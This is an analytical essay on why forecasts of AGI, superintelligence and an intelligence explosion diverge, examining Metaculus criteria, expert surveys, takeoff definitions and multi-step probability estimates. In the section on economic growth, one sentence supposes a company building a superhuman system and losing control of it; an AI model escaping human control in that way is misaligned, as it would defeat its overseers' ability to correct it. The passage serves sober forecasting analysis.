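Combining distributions doesn't help when forecasters mean different events by "the singularity". If one gives it a 40 per cent chance by 2045 and another gives it 60 per cent, they may not disagree, and the average of 50 per cent would not estimate the probability of either event.

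### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, whose members graded their own scenario *AI 2027*, divides the route to superintelligence into stages. Its main milestones are these:

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the programmers in a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all the human researchers as well |
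| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match or exceed the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A sequence of milestones is more useful than one date because people can test it as it unfolds. If the first milestone arrives on time and the second doesn't, forecasters learn that research is harder to automate than coding. They can also revise one stage without starting again. Sarma and colleagues report that *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his AGI estimate in late 2025 from about 2027 to about 2030.

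The last milestone is the hardest to check because "twice as much" requires a scale for measuring the gap between a typical professional and the best one. Chess ratings could serve as such a scale, but there are none for strategy or scientific judgement. The earlier milestones don't need one because a company either still needs its programmers or doesn't, though it might keep some on for legal reasons or out of caution.

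Metaculus asks about a gap between stages too. In October 2025, forecasters' median estimate was that superintelligence would follow weakly general AI after 32.8 months, with an interquartile range of about 9 months to more than 11 years. Adding the median gap to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in the middle of 2030. Yet the median date for general AI, which sounds like a lesser achievement, was June 2033.

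It is hard to see how a superintelligence could go three years without being able to direct the assembly of a model Ferrari. The forecasts may conflict partly because only 332 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,800 for general AI, and because medians can't simply be added together. Forecasters probably also treat each question separately, focusing on its particular rules.

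### Looking for the change in economic growth

Some forecasters ask what will happen to the economy rather than what machines will be able to do. One common threshold for "explosive growth" is an increase in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30 per cent, output doubles in just over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent.

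This threshold is hard to reach by accident and does not require a definition of intelligence. But if a war reduced world output by 25 per cent and the economy recovered the next year, growth in that year would be 33 per cent. A good question would therefore count only growth above the previous peak and require it to last for several years. It would also need a rule for later revisions to the figures.

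Crossing the threshold would not show what caused the growth. Nordhaus's tests of productivity and the share of income going to capital would help to show whether machines were responsible. The event that worries many researchers most could also happen without the threshold being crossed. If a company built a superhuman system and lost control of it before selling anything, world output might never rise.

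Paul Christiano proposed a related test in 2018 to distinguish a gradual takeoff from an abrupt one. He asked whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The table shows two imaginary economies that both end with a one-year doubling.

| Year | Growth in a gradual takeoff | Growth in an abrupt takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
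| 3 | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 30% | 4% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% |
| 6 | 60% | 10% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

In the gradual case, output grows 2.4-fold from the start of year 2 to the end of year 5, so the four-year doubling comes first. In the abrupt case, output grows by only 24 per cent in the four years before the final jump. People in the gradual economy would have had years of extraordinary growth as a warning.

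Christiano's test gives the order of two events but no date for either. Even a slow takeoff, in his sense, would bring faster growth than any in history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead defines takeoff speed by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes or days. A three-year transition in which the economy grew as in the gradual column would be slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom.

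Sarma and colleagues point out that the two definitions can diverge further if AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before companies release it. The period Bostrom measures would then have begun while the economy, which Christiano measures, still looked normal.

### Years of AI progress in months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years happen within "months or less". This definition applies directly to AI research, so it covers changes inside laboratories that economic thresholds would miss.

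If AI took over all AI research, and recent estimates of how research effort turns into progress continued to hold, the pace of progress would increase roughly tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes there are no other obstacles, but Chan and colleagues list several possible ones, including shortages of computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more.

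"Years" and "months" are still imprecise. Compressing two years into twelve months doubles the pace, while compressing ten years into one month multiplies it by 120. The next table is based on the assumption that progress follows a hyperbola, with its pace reaching ten times the initial level after 18 months.

| Advances compressed | Speed-up | Time after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Two years into twelve months | 2 times | 10 months |
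| Ten years into twelve months | 10 times | 18 months |
| Ten years into one month | 120 times | 19.8 months |

So on this curve, choosing a modest threshold instead of a demanding one moves the explosion by almost ten months. But the two demanding thresholds are less than two months apart, because the curve is so steep by then. If progress did accelerate like this, people would soon stop arguing about the definition, though they could go on for years if the pace levelled off at three times its old rate.

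The definition also depends on how long the advances "would otherwise take", which nobody can observe. Researchers could use the pace of some past period as a baseline, but AI was already helping with research in 2026, so choosing 2026 rather than 2022 would change the speed-up they calculate.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report standard indicators, such as AI's share of research contributions and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Some companies already publish such figures. OpenAI, for example, found that its AI agents ran for 3.1 working days per human working day in mid-August 2026. Agents can run for a long time without producing useful research, and Li and colleagues caution that the figure describes how much OpenAI uses its agents and does not estimate how much research they add.

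The paper, which Jack Clark co-wrote, was published in September 2026. It concludes that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. A month later, in Bangkok, Clark said there was convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. Both statements can be true if by "singularity" he meant a general acceleration of science, but anyone who uses the word for an intelligence explosion in the paper's sense would have to conclude that it had not started.

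### The same researchers, 69 years apart

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called high-level machine intelligence. It also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

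| Question | Median in the 2022 survey | Median in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

Each date is the year by which researchers thought there was a 50 per cent chance that machines would reach the milestone. In 2023 the two medians were 69 years apart, although the questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier. Machines that could do every task could do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, but some tasks may not belong to any occupation.

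Respondents may have given full automation of labour a later date because "occupations" made them think of nurses, plumbers and judges, while "tasks" made them think of things one could put in a benchmark. Those asked about occupations had also first considered several particular jobs. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, which would explain a later date. This seems less likely because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases.

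Both medians also moved in a single year, one by 13 years and the other by 48. ChatGPT had just arrived, so researchers had reason to expect faster progress, but opinions that changed this much in a year cannot have been very firm. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. For example, one can ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50 per cent, or for the chance by 2050.

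A writer who quotes the survey can therefore make AGI sound close by citing 2047 or remote by citing 2116, and either citation would be accurate.

### What an expert panel means by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records across many subjects). In June 2026, it published the panel's answers about AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

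The panel's dates are 15 to 18 years later than Metaculus's October 2032, but this doesn't necessarily mean the panel expects AGI that much later, because the two questions set different standards. The panel's question requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, and the event counts as having happened when most of the panel agree that it has. Metaculus's question doesn't require such breadth, but it does require a robot, which the panel's definition leaves out.

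The panel's years are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the panel gave a median probability of 80 per cent. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would see an even chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives this century, so her overall probability of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Her overall probability would reach 50 per cent only when her conditional probability reached 62.5 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. That would happen after 2050, but the published median is not enough to work out how long after.

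The superforecasters' 2047 happens to match the AI Impacts median for machines doing every task, but the two groups answered different questions. The AI Impacts question covers physical work, requires machines to be cheaper than people, and has no condition about 2100. The matching year is therefore no reason to think that the two groups agree about AI.

### A clear question that proved hard to settle

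Metaculus's question about weakly general AI has four criteria, all of them harder to apply than they look, even though three contain numbers. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said that AI had reportedly met three of the four, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. Five months later the question was still open, and the median forecast had moved to 2028.

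The Turing test criterion refers to the Loebner Prize, a defunct competition that was last held in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) had a median of July 2031, but the site closed it in March 2025 and resolved it as "Ambiguous". The AGI question avoids this outcome by accepting any test "of the type" that would win the medal, but then someone has to decide which tests are similar enough. GPT-4.5 succeeded in five-minute chats that were mostly small talk. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this criterion is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, which would mean that friendly conversations should not count.

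GPT-3 probably did not meet the Winograd criterion. The question's example of a suitable test is Winogrande, a larger and harder set of sentences than the original. OpenAI reported in its GPT-3 paper that the model scored about 78 per cent on Winogrande, well below the required 90. It came close to 90 only on the original set. Later models do much better, so GPT-3's shortfall mainly affects the date on which the criterion counts as met.

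GPT-4 scored high enough on the SAT, but a system qualifies only if its training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies train their models on huge collections of text from the internet, where old exams are easy to find. Outsiders cannot inspect that text, and the company itself may not have counted the exams in it.

Montezuma's Revenge has the clearest criterion, but few people have a reason to test it. Researchers who train AI on Atari games have often allowed about 38 days of play for each game, roughly nine times the criterion's 100-hour limit. A company that sells coding assistants gains little from teaching one to play the game. The criterion could therefore remain unmet for years after a system capable of meeting it exists.

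Finally, one system has to do all four, whereas Mollick's list names three different models. Metaculus requires a system unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or describe what it sees in the game. This rules out a collection of specialised programs. It is less clear whether it also rules out a chatbot that writes and runs a separate program to play the game, as a modern AI agent might well do.

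To settle such disputes, the question's author chooses two AI experts, and the three of them vote. This will produce an answer, but forecasters then have to predict how three people will interpret the wording. A developer's "confident credible statement" that its system meets the criteria can also settle the question, so a press release might be enough.

The resolution date will be the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the judges decide much later. If they ruled in 2029 that a model announced in 2027 had qualified, weakly general AI would officially have arrived in 2027, though nobody would have known it until the ruling.

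The Manifold market about the same milestone also required industry experts to agree. One person refused to bet because he considered industry experts biased. Another bet against the milestone because of the game and the requirement of a unified system, not because of the Turing test. So forecasters disagreed about which of the same four criteria was the obstacle.

### Meeting the criteria without the change that mattered

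A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and change very little. The exam questions in the harder version come from a set published in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57 per cent of the time. This suggests that it may have seen some of the questions during training, so a high score might partly reflect memory.

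Forecasters have also been asked whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. Li and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated argument about one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. The Clay Institute described the problem as apparently settled but said that its evaluation would take time.

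The argument shows that a smooth flow can break down if an outside force acts on the fluid. The prize rules allow such a force, but many mathematicians would also like to know what happens without one, which the argument doesn't settle. Forecasters who gave a high probability may therefore turn out to be right 14 years early, on a version of the problem they may not have had in mind. Solving the problem also did not by itself cure a disease or raise anyone's income.

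Metaculus's harder question could also remain unresolved during an intelligence explosion, because it requires an AI that can assemble a model car. An AI might automate all of AI research without being able to do that.

Sarma and colleagues suggest avoiding this confusion by separating three stages. First, a capability exists, often only inside the company that built it. Then companies put it into products that many people use. Later, it measurably affects work, security or the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. This is sensible, but it replaces one date with three, and the gaps between them may be the hardest part to predict. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, while American factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity.

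### Is AGI a single threshold?

A deeper objection is that there may be no threshold to predict. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, and the same system may write expert code but fail at simple physical reasoning. If this unevenness persists, there is no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine the abilities into one measure.

Sarma and colleagues discuss an attempt to combine them, in which Dan Hendrycks and others divided human cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scored AI models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 got 27 per cent and GPT-5 got 57 per cent. The total is easy to plot, but it can mislead. If the ten areas count equally, a system that matched people in nine of them but had no long-term memory would score 90 per cent, even though it could not remember on Tuesday what a colleague had told it on Monday.

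The RAND report accepts part of the objection and rejects the rest. If AGI means doing all tasks as well as a human expert, the definition is still coherent, because one can ask whether people are still better at any task. But partial progress becomes hard to interpret, because a system that surpasses people in 80 per cent of areas may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20 per cent. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that forecasters say exactly what they are predicting and track several dimensions of ability.

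I find no fault with the definition's logic, but "all tasks" means the date depends on the last task, which may be the least important.

A machine that could do everything except restore old paintings would not be AGI under this definition, though it would already have transformed the economy.

Tracking several dimensions avoids that problem, though it doesn't produce a single date. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments reconsider their plans if AI completes software projects that take people several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Officials could respond to either development without deciding whether AGI had arrived.

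### Agreeing on the words and still disagreeing

Precise wording can also hide a disagreement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on the probability of AGI by 2043, defining AGI as something like AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the same definition in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* and estimated 0.4 per cent.

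They estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results. The table shows how the combined probability falls with each step.

| What must happen by 2043 | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms, and AI learns faster than people | 24% |
| It also costs less than $25 an hour to run | 3.8% |
| Companies also build cheap, capable robots | 2.3% |
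| They also produce enough chips and electricity | 1.1% |
| Regulation, caution, war, pandemics and depressions also do not derail it | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the definition as requiring systems already deployed at scale, which is why they included robots, chip factories and wars. Someone who thought an affordable system in a laboratory was enough could stop at the second row and get an answer nearly ten times as high, and someone who also ignored cost could stop at the first row and get an answer within the judges' range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that every step is necessary. Their probability for running costs, the lowest of the ten, also depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which Kurzweil and Cotra had to guess too.

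Some disagreement remains even when everyone interprets a question the same way. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists spent months discussing the risks of AI and still disagreed substantially at the end. They also observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. Careful wording makes it possible to measure how much such people disagree, but not to determine who is right before the event.
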